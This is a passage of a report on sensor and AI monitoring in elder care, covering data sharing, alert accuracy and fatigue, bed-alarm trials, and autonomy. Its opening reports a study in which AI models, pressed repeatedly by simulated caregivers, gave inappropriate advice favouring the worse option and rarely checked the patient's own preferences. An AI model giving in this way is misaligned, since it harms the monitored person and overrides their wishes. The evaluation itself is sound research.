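| Model | Advice became inappropriate: no preference | Advice became inappropriate: caregiver wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.7% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.9% | 46.5% |
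| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.2% | 77.0% |

Most of the models rarely gave in on their first reply. Across all three kinds of case, Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7% of conversations after one reply, 42% after two and 70% after five. Someone who tests a care agent with a single difficult question could easily miss the problem.

For 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers also compared the effect of a patient asking for the worse option with that of an adult child asking for it. The patient's request raised the failure rate by 35.4 points and the child's by 33.4. The difference was -2.0 points (interval -8.3 to 4.5), so the two requests seem to have affected the models about equally.

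A parent's wishes about her own care should carry more weight than her child's. An adult with capacity can choose a treatment that her doctor thinks is worse, but her son has no right to choose it for her. Yet Mishra and colleagues found that when the child wanted the worse option, only about 14% of the AI replies examined included a question about the parent's preferences or a recommendation to check them.

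The exact figures are uncertain. The caregivers were simulated and kept pressing for the same thing, so the study can't show how often this happens in real families. Two medical trainees also reviewed 30 pairs of conversations. By their ratings, asking for the worse option raised failures by 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 points by the AI judge's ratings. The intervals around both trainees' estimates reached zero, so their ratings don't rule out that there was no increase.

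Some of that gap comes from how the researchers picked the pairs. They chose only neutral conversations in which the judge had found no fault, and each trainee found fault with eight of these. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, the trainees and the judge counted almost the same number of failures, 13 or 14 out of 30. So the judge seems to have been too lenient with neutral conversations, which would exaggerate the effect of the caregiver's request.

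CareDistance did not test agents that act on sensor data, but such an agent would face similar pressure for months. An exhausted son might repeatedly ask it to stop waking him when his father gets up. Of the five personas, the caregiver who stressed practical limits caused the most failures in every model when the prompt also asked for the worse option. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 65% of the time with this persona and the request, compared with 34% with the request alone. The son does need sleep, and the agent should help him find someone else to take the night alerts before anyone switches them off.

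Telling the model to put the patient first helps only partly. When this instruction was tested in the cases about children, failures with a persona and a request for the worse option fell from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider should therefore lock some settings so that the account holder can't talk the agent into cancelling a safety alert or overriding the monitored person's recorded wishes. A named nurse or care manager should have to approve such changes. Before using an agent, staff can also make the same bad request five times in a row to see whether it complies.

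### Care workers are watched too

Sensors in a private home also record the people who work there. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held in 2024, in which 18 home-care aides and six nursing assistants from care facilities discussed an imagined monitoring system. They therefore described hopes and fears rather than experience of a working product. All the aides were Pacific Islanders, and workers elsewhere may have different concerns.

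Several aides thought cameras could protect them. They described clients who were rude or violent, and families who did not believe them when they reported it. But they also feared that relatives or agencies would judge them from footage without knowing what had led up to it. One said relatives already texted her to question how she handled their mother. She proposed a sign that would show caregivers when the family was watching. Other participants suggested a button for recording what they were doing, or a way to turn the camera off.

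Replacing the camera with a less revealing sensor may not solve this. In a warm-up exercise about an imaginary smart toilet, several aides worried that its data would show that they sometimes used clients' bathrooms, which they were not allowed to do. Data from a motion sensor or radar unit in the bathroom could show this too.

Workers may also want to monitor clients more than the clients would accept. Workshop participants proposed an ankle monitor and a leash, and one liked the idea of catching a client with diabetes who had secretly eaten chocolate. Workers' wishes deserve consideration, but the agent should not automatically follow them.

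An off switch is harder to judge, because an aide could use it to protect her privacy or to hide neglect. One reasonable compromise is to turn off video and sound while the aide gives personal care and can see if the client falls. A light should show when recording resumes. If the aide or the client reports an incident, the agency should save any recording and hear the aide's account before drawing conclusions.

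Using a fall camera to check an aide's timekeeping is function creep, the use of equipment for a purpose beyond the one first agreed. Relatives who suspect abuse should ask the local adult protection service how to investigate it lawfully.

### Where the data go next

The vendor usually stores the readings on its own servers, where the family can't see who uses them. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans warn in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) that families, clinicians, insurers and commercial platforms may share data without transparent oversight.

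A vendor's staff or hackers may look at the data. Solovey (2020) described smart-home devices, including those that monitor older people, as a popular target for cyberattacks. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the home-camera company Ring of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos and of failing to keep hackers out. According to the FTC, one hacker used a camera to proposition and threaten an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

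Insurers may use data to decide what to pay for. ProPublica's *You Snooze, You Lose* (2018) reported that breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea were sending usage data to insurers, some of which refused to pay if patients did not use the machines enough. An insurer that pays for a bed sensor could set a similar condition, and the person would lose money by unplugging it.

Police can obtain bodily data too. In 2017 an Ohio judge allowed prosecutors to use pacemaker records against Ross Compton, whom they accused of setting fire to his own house. A vendor can promise to require a valid legal order from police before sharing data with them, and it can delete readings it no longer needs, but it can't honestly promise that police will never see its data.

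A vendor may also fail and sell its users' data. Character.AI, which ran AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. User data will go with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval. An older person's conversations with a care companion could be sold in the same way, along with years of sleep and bathroom records.

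How far the law protects these data depends on where the person lives and who supplies the device. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a vendor that sells directly to families. HIPAA may therefore protect a mattress pad's data if a hospital supplies the pad, but not if a daughter buys the same one online. The FTC can still act against deceptive privacy promises, and it requires many health apps and devices outside HIPAA to notify customers of a breach. Some states go further, such as Washington, which requires a separate signed authorisation before a company sells someone's health data.

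The European Union and the United Kingdom give health data special protection, no matter who supplies the device. A vendor or care provider must have a legal basis for using the data, state what it will use them for, and keep them no longer than that purpose requires. The monitored person can ask for a copy and, in many cases, for deletion. These rules generally don't apply to a daughter who looks at the readings purely as a family matter, so the family has to set its own rules for her.

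Under American bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to pass on personal data can sell it only if the sale is consistent with that promise, or if a court approves the sale after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed. But many privacy policies allow data to pass to a new owner, so there may be no such promise to enforce. Before buying a monitoring service, the family should check its policy for this clause and ask how to delete all the data if they stop using it.

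### A worked access table

Suppose a woman of 84 lives alone and has heart failure. She has agreed to use a mattress sensor pad, a front-door sensor and a connected scale. Her daughter lives an hour away, a neighbour has a key, and an aide comes every morning. The woman has capacity, so she can change any row of the table below, and her instructions to the AI come first. Her daughter can add reminders if her mother agrees, but can't give herself more access. If the woman later becomes unable to make a particular decision, her substitute decision-maker makes that decision but doesn't take over the whole account.

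The time limits are suggestions, and the law may require some records to be kept longer. If a vendor refuses the terms in the last row, the family should consider that when choosing a product.

| Recipient | What they receive | Purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | Everything, in a form she can read, and a list of who has looked at it | To check it and decide who else sees it | As long as anyone else has it |
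| Neighbour with a key | A request to check on her | To reach her quickly | 24 hours |
| Daughter | Urgent alerts and a weekly summary her mother has approved, with no log of visitors or conversations | To arrange help and keep in touch | 30 days |
| Aide | How often she got up last night | To plan the morning's care | Until the end of the visit |
| Care agency | When an alert went out and when someone answered | To check that the service works | 90 days |
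| Heart-failure nurse | Daily weight and changes in night-time breathing | To adjust treatment | As long as medical-record rules require |
| Vendor | Readings and fault reports, with no use for advertising or AI training unless she separately agrees | To run and repair the system | 14 days for raw readings, 90 days for summaries, and deletion of everything within 30 days of cancellation |
| Insurer | Confirmation that she has the service, but no readings | To pay the bill | As long as billing rules require |
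| Police | Nothing routinely, and only the records named in a valid legal order or needed to find her in an emergency | To investigate a crime or find her | As long as the case requires |
| Buyer of the vendor | Nothing until she accepts the new owner | To continue the service | The vendor deletes her data if she has not accepted within 30 days |

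## Setting alerts that people can answer

In the access table above, the neighbour with a key receives only a request to check on the woman. He will probably hurry over the first time. If he finds her well on the first ten visits, he may finish his dinner before responding to the eleventh alert, which could be for a fall. A family or care home can estimate in advance how many needless visits a system will cause.

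### How many alerts are real

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that report a real event. It depends on how many events each person has per day (r), what share of them the detector catches (its sensitivity, s), and how many false alerts it gives per person per day (f). The detector gives s × r real alerts per person per day, so:

positive predictive value = (s × r) / (s × r + f)

A care home with 100 residents who each fall 1.5 times a year has about 0.41 falls a day, and a detector with 95% sensitivity catches 0.39 of them. If the detector also gives a false alert for 1% of residents each day, staff receive one false alert a day, so 0.39 of the 1.39 daily alerts, or 28%, are real. In a bigger home, real and false alerts both rise in proportion to the number of residents, so staff have more alerts to answer but the same share are real.

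Most staff could tolerate one false alert a day, but a system may also watch for wandering, long bathroom visits, missed meals, and abnormal pulse or breathing. Six such channels, each with a 1% false-alert rate, give about six false alerts a day.

The share of alerts that are real falls sharply when the event is rare. Suppose one of 100 residents falls ill every ten days, and software that checks everyone daily has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It catches 0.08 new illnesses a day and wrongly flags about five well residents, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. Nurses would examine about 60 well people for each ill one. If each illness lasts five days and alerts on any of those days count as real, the share rises to about 7%. If only first-day alerts count, raising sensitivity to 100% would still leave the share at about 2%, but cutting false alerts from 5% to 0.5% of residents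 a day would raise it to about 14%.

These rates are assumptions, and real detectors can be much worse. The fall rate is about right, since *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per resident per year. Three tests on real falls show that the other two numbers are harder to achieve together.

- Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, gave 62 residents in Boston a pendant to wear for six months. It caught 17 of the 89 falls that staff recorded, and 111 of its 128 alerts matched no recorded fall.
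- Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, put depth cameras on the ceilings of seven residents' rooms in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. The AI caught 39 of 74 falls that researchers confirmed on video, and 45% of its alerts were real.
- In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, 16 older people wore a prototype for 15,500 hours in all. It caught 12 of 15 falls and gave 0.049 false alarms per hour, or just over one a day for someone who never takes it off.

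The last column of the table shows what share of alerts would be real if each detector performed the same way in a home where residents fall 1.7 times a year.

| Detector | Falls caught | False alerts a day per 100 residents | Real alerts in the study | Real alerts at 1.7 falls a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 95% | 1 | – | 31% |
| Pendant (Lipsitz and colleagues) | 19% | 1 | 13% | 8% |
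| Ceiling camera (Kamo and colleagues) | 53% | 18 | 45% | 1.4% |
| Worn prototype (*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*) | 80% | 118 | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The pendant achieved the assumed false-alert rate but missed four in five falls. The worn prototype caught most falls, but in a home with 100 residents it would produce a false alert every 12 minutes. If each check took five minutes, responding to these false alerts would take about ten hours of work a day.

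The camera's 45% is high mainly because the residents fell so often, about once every four days. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure to a home where the camera would achieve closer to 1%. The 1% estimate may be too low, because people with Parkinson's disease may also make more movements that resemble falls, so the camera might give fewer false alerts elsewhere.

Staff records are also an imperfect measure of falls. In the Japanese home, staff reported only 21 of the 74 falls, so some of the pendant's "false" alerts in Boston may have been falls that nobody noticed. The gap in staff records is also the best argument for the camera, which missed nearly half the falls but still caught almost twice as many as staff reported.

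### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue means that people respond to alerts more slowly, or not at all, because too many earlier alerts turned out not to matter. This is partly sensible, because a worker who has answered 60 alerts in a row and found the resident well each time has reason to expect the same from the next one. She also often has someone in front of her who needs help now.

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that more than 80% need no action. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. According to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*,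 the main cause of false alarms is limits that don't fit the patient, as when a monitor keeps sounding for a man whose pulse is always slow.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how quickly staff confirmed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones, and a quarter of the low-severity alarms waited more than 14 minutes. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five. So when staff are busy, they seem to keep answering urgent alarms quickly and let the others wait. This is a good reason to grade alerts by urgency, as long as few of them get the top grade.

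Care workers are rarely near a monitor, and their alerts often arrive on a phone they carry. For *Distant Presence*, Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues (2026) interviewed 49 care workers and managers in Swedish dementia care and spent several days in each of three care homes. In one filmed visit, a resident was describing a neighbour's garden when the worker's phone sounded. The resident broke off, resumed, and then turned to the researcher while the worker looked at the screen. Another worker said it was "really stressful" that "it beeps everywhere". Some of the beeping came from a separate scheduling app, so a home that counts only its sensor alerts will underestimate the interruptions.

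The workers also valued the monitoring because it let residents use the toilet in peace and let night staff check a screen instead of opening a door and frightening someone. Experienced workers had learned which alerts to dismiss, a skill that Iversen and colleagues call alarm competence. One turned off an alarm from an unoccupied room without checking, because she knew a cleaner had probably set it off. She was very likely right, but she would have missed a confused resident who had wandered in. The study included only people with at least two years in dementia care and did not time their responses. New or temporary staff, who don't know the residents, may find it harder to tell which alerts matter.

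Some staff avoid alerts. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of alarms that sound when someone gets up. In care homes, staff occasionally turned the alarms off, left dead batteries in place or claimed that pagers were broken. In *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026), an article from the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily, the marketing director of a company that supplies care-home platforms acknowledged that some devices give frequent false alerts and add to the workload.

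An alert can also be accurate but not worth sending. The people with Alzheimer's disease in the mattress-pad study by Soreq and colleagues left their beds 3.5 times a night on average. If 20 residents like them had bed-exit sensors, staff would receive about 70 alerts a night. Every alert could be correct, giving a positive predictive value of 100%, even if nobody needed help. A home should record how many alerts led staff to do something useful, as well as how many were true.

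### What needless alerts cost the monitored person

Needless alerts also disturb the person in bed. An alarm in the room wakes her, and so does a worker who comes in to check on it. One of the Swedish workers pointed out that unexpected visits can make someone with dementia anxious. Staff in several of the studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed believed that alarms made some people more agitated and confused, and so more likely to fall.

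People may also change how they live to avoid setting off an alert. Iversen and colleagues cite interviews by Berridge with older tenants who had sensors at home. Some were constantly on guard against alerts that might bother their families, and worried about staying in the bathroom or napping for "too long". A system that learns their routine could then treat this cautious behavior as normal.

False health alerts can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. Many care-home residents carry bacteria in their urine without being ill, so a urine test after a false infection alert may be positive and lead to antibiotics the resident doesn't need. At the rates in the illness example, about 60 well people would face this risk for each ill one. This is another reason to ask about symptoms before testing.

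Alarms can also leave other residents with less care. Hospital nurses told researchers that patients with alarms drew care away from those without them, and some patients set theirs off on purpose because it brought a nurse faster. This suggests that the ordinary call bell was too slow, though it may look like misuse.

### Why bed alarms have not clearly prevented falls

Bed and chair alarms are the best-tested alerts for older people, but the results of randomised trials are disappointing. In a trial of 27,672 patients at an American community hospital, researchers promoted and supported the use of bed alarms on some of 16 nursing units but not on the others. Alarm use reached 64 days per 1,000 patient-days on the units with support, against about 2 on the others, but the change in falls did not differ significantly between the two groups (risk ratio 1.09, interval 0.85 to 1.53). Injuries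 and the use of physical restraint did not differ either. Since more than nine in ten patient-days on the supported units still had no alarm, the trial could have missed a benefit to the few patients who had one.

*REFINE (REducing Falls in In-patieNt Elderly)* (Sahota, Drummond and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by allocating sensors to individual patients. The trial randomly assigned 1,839 patients, with an average age of about 85, on wards for older people in Nottingham to have either pressure sensors on the bed and chair or usual care. When a patient got up, the sensor alerted a pager carried by a nurse or nursing aide, and nobody was responsible for more than five sensors. There were 8.71 bedside falls per 1,000 bed-days with the sensors and 9.84 without them. The adjusted ratio was 0.90 (0.66 to 1.22), so the sensors could have done moderate good or moderate harm.

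In the first two days after a patient joined the trial, the risk of a first bedside fall was 40% lower with a sensor, but after five days it was 36% higher. Staff may have paid more attention to a new sensor than to a familiar one. Both differences could also be due to chance.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reducing alarm use on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne. Each ward started with its usual alarms, then at a randomly chosen time either cut their use to below 3% of patients or tried to stop altogether. Managers and clinicians had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days would be acceptable, given that alarms cost money, take time and disturb sleep.

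The estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed-days with fewer alarms and 0.90 with none. The upper limit was just under the acceptable 2 with fewer alarms but 3.68 with none, so the trial can't rule out that removing every alarm causes a meaningful number of falls. Patients on the wards that tried to stop using alarms reported fewer nights disturbed by them, but did not rate their sleep better overall. Many wards also missed their targets, and those meant to have no alarms met theirs in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. The result supports using fewer, more carefully chosen alarms more strongly than it supports a ban.

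The main reason for these results is probably that staff could not arrive in time. The Nottingham sensors waited five seconds before sending a signal. The person with the pager then had to notice the signal, leave whoever they were helping and walk to the bed. Pu and colleagues cite an observational study in which staff took 65 seconds on average to respond if no nurse was already in the room. An unsteady person can stand up and fall within a few seconds, and someone shuffling at 0.4 metres a second could be 26 metres away by the time staff respond.

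People also fall while doing many things besides getting out of bed. In the Japanese home, 30% of recorded falls happened while residents were reaching for something. A bed sensor gives no useful warning if a man who has been up for an hour falls while leaning over to pick up his slippers.

Equipment problems made things worse in Nottingham. The researchers recorded 120 faults. In 29 of these, the pager worked but had been left on a desk or in a drawer, or taken home.

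Better alarms might prevent more falls. *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* describes a Taiwanese hospital where a mattress gave a three-stage warning as patients prepared to leave the bed, and staff could speak to them through a mobile device. Falls were 88% lower than on a ward with the older system. Staff can speak to a patient much sooner than they can reach the bed, so an effect is plausible, but the study was not randomised and 88% is a far larger reduction than in any trial. The Swiss radar described earlier also did better than a floor mat, but that comparison was not randomised either. Newer technology does not guarantee fewer falls, though. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* describes a trial of wearable movement sensors in which the odds of falling were 1.54 times as high with the sensors (0.91 to 2.61).

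Detecting a fall can spare someone hours on the floor, but families often believe that an alarm almost guarantees the person won't fall.

### How existing services respond

In the Wuxi call-out, 19 minutes passed between the alert and the ambulance call. The first five were spent ringing the woman, and the next 11 passed between the call to her family and their report from her home. Faster software could have saved almost none of this time, but a neighbour with a key might have saved ten minutes.

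Hefei's three-tier scheme has much longer delays, since its door alerts go out only after 24 hours without activity. Xinhua quotes the official in charge as saying it is almost impossible to find people at risk through inspections alone. That is believable, since staff would have to visit 600 homes a day to learn what they can from a dozen alerts. But a woman who falls just after shutting her front door could lie there for a day before an alert goes out. The scheme protects people from going undiscovered for several days, but anyone at high risk of falling also needs something faster.

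林 and 乐 quote a sociologist at Wuhan University who warns that monitoring water and electricity use, as Guangzhou does, may bring help too late after a heart attack or stroke. City officials say neighbourhood workers also spend time checking false alerts set off when residents are away. To limit this extra work, the city combines the checks with regular visits by existing care staff. Residents can decline to take part.

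An "away" button would prevent some of these alerts if people remembered to press it. Hospitals could also report admissions automatically, but residents would then have to agree to share that information with the utility scheme, and some may reasonably prefer an occasional needless phone call.

### Choosing the settings

The right delay depends on whether an alert is meant to prevent a fall or to find someone who has fallen. An alert meant to prevent a fall must reach somebody close by within seconds, so it makes sense only for a few people at high risk in a staffed building. One meant to find someone after a fall can wait until most harmless causes have passed. One Swedish worker described giving residents two or three minutes to come back from the toilet before going in. A three-minute delay would spare residents most visits prompted by a trip to the toilet, and would add only three minutes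 to the time on the floor after a fall.

When setting thresholds, a home can start with the number of alerts that staff can answer at the worst hour. If one night worker can manage four unplanned checks, she will learn to ignore a system that produces 20. The home can then set limits for each resident, drop channels that never lead to useful action, and keep alarms for the residents most likely to benefit. Many hospitals don't do this. Stephen and colleagues cite a study of 57 American hospitals in which alarm use depended more on the ward's custom than on the patient's risk.

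Asking the person first can prevent many needless visits, but it needs a sensible time limit. A Chinese care robot described in *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* asks someone it believes has fallen whether they need help, and makes an emergency call if they don't answer within ten seconds. Ten seconds is very little time for someone who is hard of hearing, slow to find words or frightened by the robot.

*From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a prototype four-legged robot that asks a question and gives the person 60 seconds to say "okay" or press a button. Dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa can start the countdown. After the person answers, the robot doesn't ask again until they get up or open their eyes. But sleeping through the question triggers an emergency response. The paper suggests repeating the question and considering whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

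An "okay" isn't always reliable either. Someone who doesn't want to be a burden may say it after a fall, and a person with dementia may say yes to any friendly question. If a person says "okay" after a probable fall, the system should still send someone, though less urgently, unless the sensors show that the person has got up again.

If the older person doesn't answer, the alert should go to a named person who has to confirm that they are on their way. Opening the message is not enough, because relatives who see that it has been read may each assume that another has gone. Care homes disagree about whether everyone nearby should respond or only designated staff. Sending every alert to everyone can cause confusion, while naming one or two people can overload them. A workable compromise is to name one person and alert everyone else only if that person doesn't confirm within a minute or two.

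Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an alert. Calling an ambulance every time would be wasteful, since only about 1% of the alarms in the Berlin study were emergencies. But an alert that expires is worse than no system, because the family believes someone is watching. The table shows a possible plan for the woman with heart failure. She and her nurse should choose the actual limits.

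| Alert | Delay | First response | Second response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bed at night | 30 minutes | Monitoring centre rings her twice | Neighbour goes round | Centre calls an ambulance after 10 more minutes |
| Front door not opened by 10 a.m., when the aide should have come | None | Care agency rings her and the aide | Neighbour goes round | Agency sends another worker |
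| Weight up 2 kg in three days | Until 9 a.m. | Heart-failure nurse rings her that day | Nurse's deputy rings her | Clinic contacts her doctor before it closes |
| Pad or scale sends no data | Until 9 a.m. | Vendor rings her | Aide checks the plug | Vendor tells her and her daughter that monitoring is off |

The daughter can follow this on her phone, but the plan does not depend on her, since she lives an hour away and has to sleep. The neighbour needs a substitute when he goes on holiday. The family should set off a test alert now and then, including one at night if everyone has agreed, and time how long someone takes to reach the door.

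### Whether AI should filter the alerts

Software can remove many false alerts by combining sensors. If the bed is empty and the bathroom sensor detects movement, the person has probably gone to the toilet, but if no sensor detects movement, somebody should check. An AI agent could also read recent notes, ask the person a question and pass on only the alerts that still look serious.

Suppose the care home in the first example adds a filter that removes 90% of false fall alerts and, by mistake, 10% of real ones. False alerts would drop from 365 a year to about 37, and the share of alerts that are real would rise from 28% to 78%. Staff would notice the difference within days. But falls that produce no alert would rise from about 8 a year to 22, and nobody would notice, because the screen shows the same thing when a fall is missed as when there is no fall.

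The filter could still leave residents better off. If staff promptly answered 70% of real alerts before and 95% afterwards, they would reach about 122 residents a year in time instead of 100. If they were already answering nearly every alert, the filter would do harm. These response rates are invented, so a home has to measure its own to know which case applies.

Published tests tend to report false alarms more clearly than missed falls. *TaFall* (2026) describes an AI system that uses low-resolution heat sensors and ignores any event it classifies as a fall with less than 95% confidence. Over 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities, it gave false alarms on 0.00126% of the samples it processed. At one sample a second around the clock, that would mean about one false alarm per room per day. The system's 98% detection rate came from staged falls by volunteers aged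 20 to 39, so it gives little idea of how many falls by frail residents the 95% threshold would miss.

A software update can increase both the share of falls detected and the number of false alerts. After Kamo and colleagues updated their camera's software, the camera caught 68% of falls, up from 40%, but false alerts rose from about 0.12 to 0.22 per resident per day. The two periods involved different residents, so the update may not explain the whole change. A home should still expect updates to change its workload, and ask the vendor to warn it beforehand.

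The home needs a record of every alert the filter suppresses so that staff can check what it hides. In the example, it would suppress about 340 alerts a year, 14 of them for real falls. If a nurse checked a random 50 against care notes and asked the residents concerned, she would expect to find about two real falls. She should also check whether the software registered each fall that staff discover themselves. The Japanese cameras showed that staff miss many falls too, so the two checks together will still undercount missed falls. Alerts about immediate danger, such as an outside door opening on a winter night, should bypass the filter entirely.

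## Recognising when protection has become control

An accurate bed-exit alert can still leave a resident worse off. If the night worker responds by putting him back to bed every time, the resident may stop trying to get up. The system will then record fewer alerts, and the home may well count that as a success.

### Observation, interference and domination

Observing people means collecting information about them, and interfering with them means changing what they can do, for example by locking a door. Domination is harder to see. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes it roughly as being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave still has to keep the master in a good mood, because the master could withdraw that permission.

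A monitored person can be in a milder version of this position. A daughter might be able to see the readings from her mother's bedroom radar on her phone, and also lock her mother's front door from it. If she has never used the lock, she observes her mother without interfering. Whether the daughter dominates her mother depends on what would happen if she started locking the door. If the mother could change the password, or a visiting nurse would notice and could stop it, there is a check on the daughter's power. Otherwise the mother depends on her daughter's goodwill, and may start choosing her bedtime to avoid prompting a phone call.

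People can also interfere with someone without dominating them. Ulysses' sailors kept him tied to the mast because he had told them to. Similarly, a woman who asks her family to lock the door on icy nights controls the arrangement, provided they keep to her terms.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, and a loving daughter is unlikely to lock anyone in. This reply has some force in care, where everyone depends on somebody whatever the rules are. But the likelihood is hard to judge years ahead. The daughter may become exhausted, a brother may take over the account, or an update may let the software lock the door by itself. Adding a second person who can see and reverse the settings takes little effort and helps in all of these cases. If the mother has dementia, she may need that person badly, because a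 check she has to operate herself may be no use to her.

### A man who walks at night

An 86-year-old man with dementia gets up at 2 a.m. most days and walks the corridor of his care home. He has fallen twice this year. Staff who stop him for his own good are acting paternalistically, but how far they can justify it depends on why he walks.

Soft paternalism, a term associated with the philosopher Joel Feinberg, allows people to intervene only when a choice isn't really the person's own, for instance because the person is confused or missing a fact. Hard paternalism overrides even a well-informed choice. In John Stuart Mill's example, a passer-by may stop a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge to warn him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. If the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would hold him back.

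If the man in the corridor thinks he is late for work, a soft paternalist would tell him the time and offer him tea. If he is stiff, can't sleep and knows he might fall, taking him back to bed is hard paternalism. A worker often can't tell which situation he is in until she asks him, so a sensor that alerts her can serve either kind of paternalism.

Once someone has a diagnosis, soft paternalism can be used to justify almost any restriction, because staff can blame every choice on the illness. It helps to ask exactly what the person is mistaken about. A man who is wrong about the time still wants to walk, and correcting his mistake doesn't require a bed rail. Better lighting and shoes that grip would reduce his risk of falling without stopping him from walking.

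The best argument for hard paternalism here is that a broken hip could end his walking for good, so a small loss of freedom now might protect much more of it later. This argument holds only if keeping him in bed prevents fractures. The bed-alarm trials give little reason to think an alarm would prevent them, and people who stop walking lose strength, which makes the next fall more likely. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also refers to the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks.

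### When monitoring gives people more freedom

The case for monitoring is strongest when it replaces something worse, such as locked units. *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents* (van Liempd, Bolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that an estimated 50,000 people with dementia in the Netherlands live in closed units. The study followed 46 residents who moved in September 2020 from units with coded locks to a new building where they could go anywhere indoors and into the enclosed gardens. Technology such as wristbands that detect wandering stopped them from leaving the site alone. Their belongings and the whole care team moved with them.

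Average agitation fell from 54.3 before the move to 46.9 nine months later, on a scale from 29 to 203. Residents also seemed to feel more at home, with an average score of 9.9 out of 12 compared with 8.7. Mobility scores were lower one and four months after the move, so open doors alone may not be enough to keep people mobile.

The wristbands explain only part of the results, and perhaps a small part. The new home also had better lighting, more pleasant rooms and easier access to nature. The care workers who rated residents' agitation and quality of life knew that the doors had been opened. Twenty of the 46 residents had left the study by nine months, most often because they died of COVID-19. Still, the study shows that a home can use electronic monitoring to move the locked boundary from the unit door to the edge of the garden, and these residents were not obviously harmed by the change.

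An earlier Dutch study, *The experiences of people with dementia and intellectual disabilities with surveillance technologies* (2015) by Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues, describes what residents did with the extra space. It draws on fieldwork in a nursing home for people with dementia and a facility for people with intellectual disabilities. Some people wandered into new places, and some got lost there. Niemeijer's conference slides, *Safety first?* (2020), include an extract from the field notes about a man who had found a quiet spot with a view, away from the others. A nursing assistant was pleased, because the man used to sit in his bedroom all day.

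The bracelets opened doors for some residents, which made the doors more frustrating for others. One woman tried to follow a man into the next hallway and ended up back where she started. "They always take things from you that you want to do," she said. Another resident agreed that a bracelet meant freedom but didn't want to wear one, because "then everybody will know you belong to something.. like a patient". Both reactions make sense, and neither would be visible in an average satisfaction score.

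Some staff kept doors locked even when residents had tracking technology, because it felt safer. One worker worried that a resident might wander off while the worker was busy, fall and lie on the cold floor. Her concern was reasonable if nobody else could have gone to help. But making a resident wear a tracking bracelet behind a locked door takes away some of their privacy without giving them any more freedom.

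Night checks raise the same problem. Some of the Swedish care workers described earlier liked being able to look at a screen instead of opening a bedroom door. But in three other Swedish nursing homes, 44 of about 50 residents had cameras in their rooms to complement ordinary night surveillance, according to *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*. If a home promises that cameras will let residents sleep undisturbed, it should be able to say which night rounds it has stopped.

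Given the results of the telecare trials, a family can't count on sensors to keep a relative out of a care home, so they should judge the sensors by what they do for that relative at home now.

### How monitoring restricts people

Monitoring can take away a person's freedom even when nobody physically confines them. In *Active subjects of passive monitoring* (2017), Clara Berridge describes low-income older tenants in the United States whose housing offered a motion-sensor system called QuietCare. Some of the tenants she interviewed had the worry mentioned earlier about napping or staying in the bathroom "too long". Others refused the system, gave it up or used it in ways its designers had not intended. They were deciding for themselves whether and how to use the sensors, while the people who promoted the system cared mainly about safety and efficiency.

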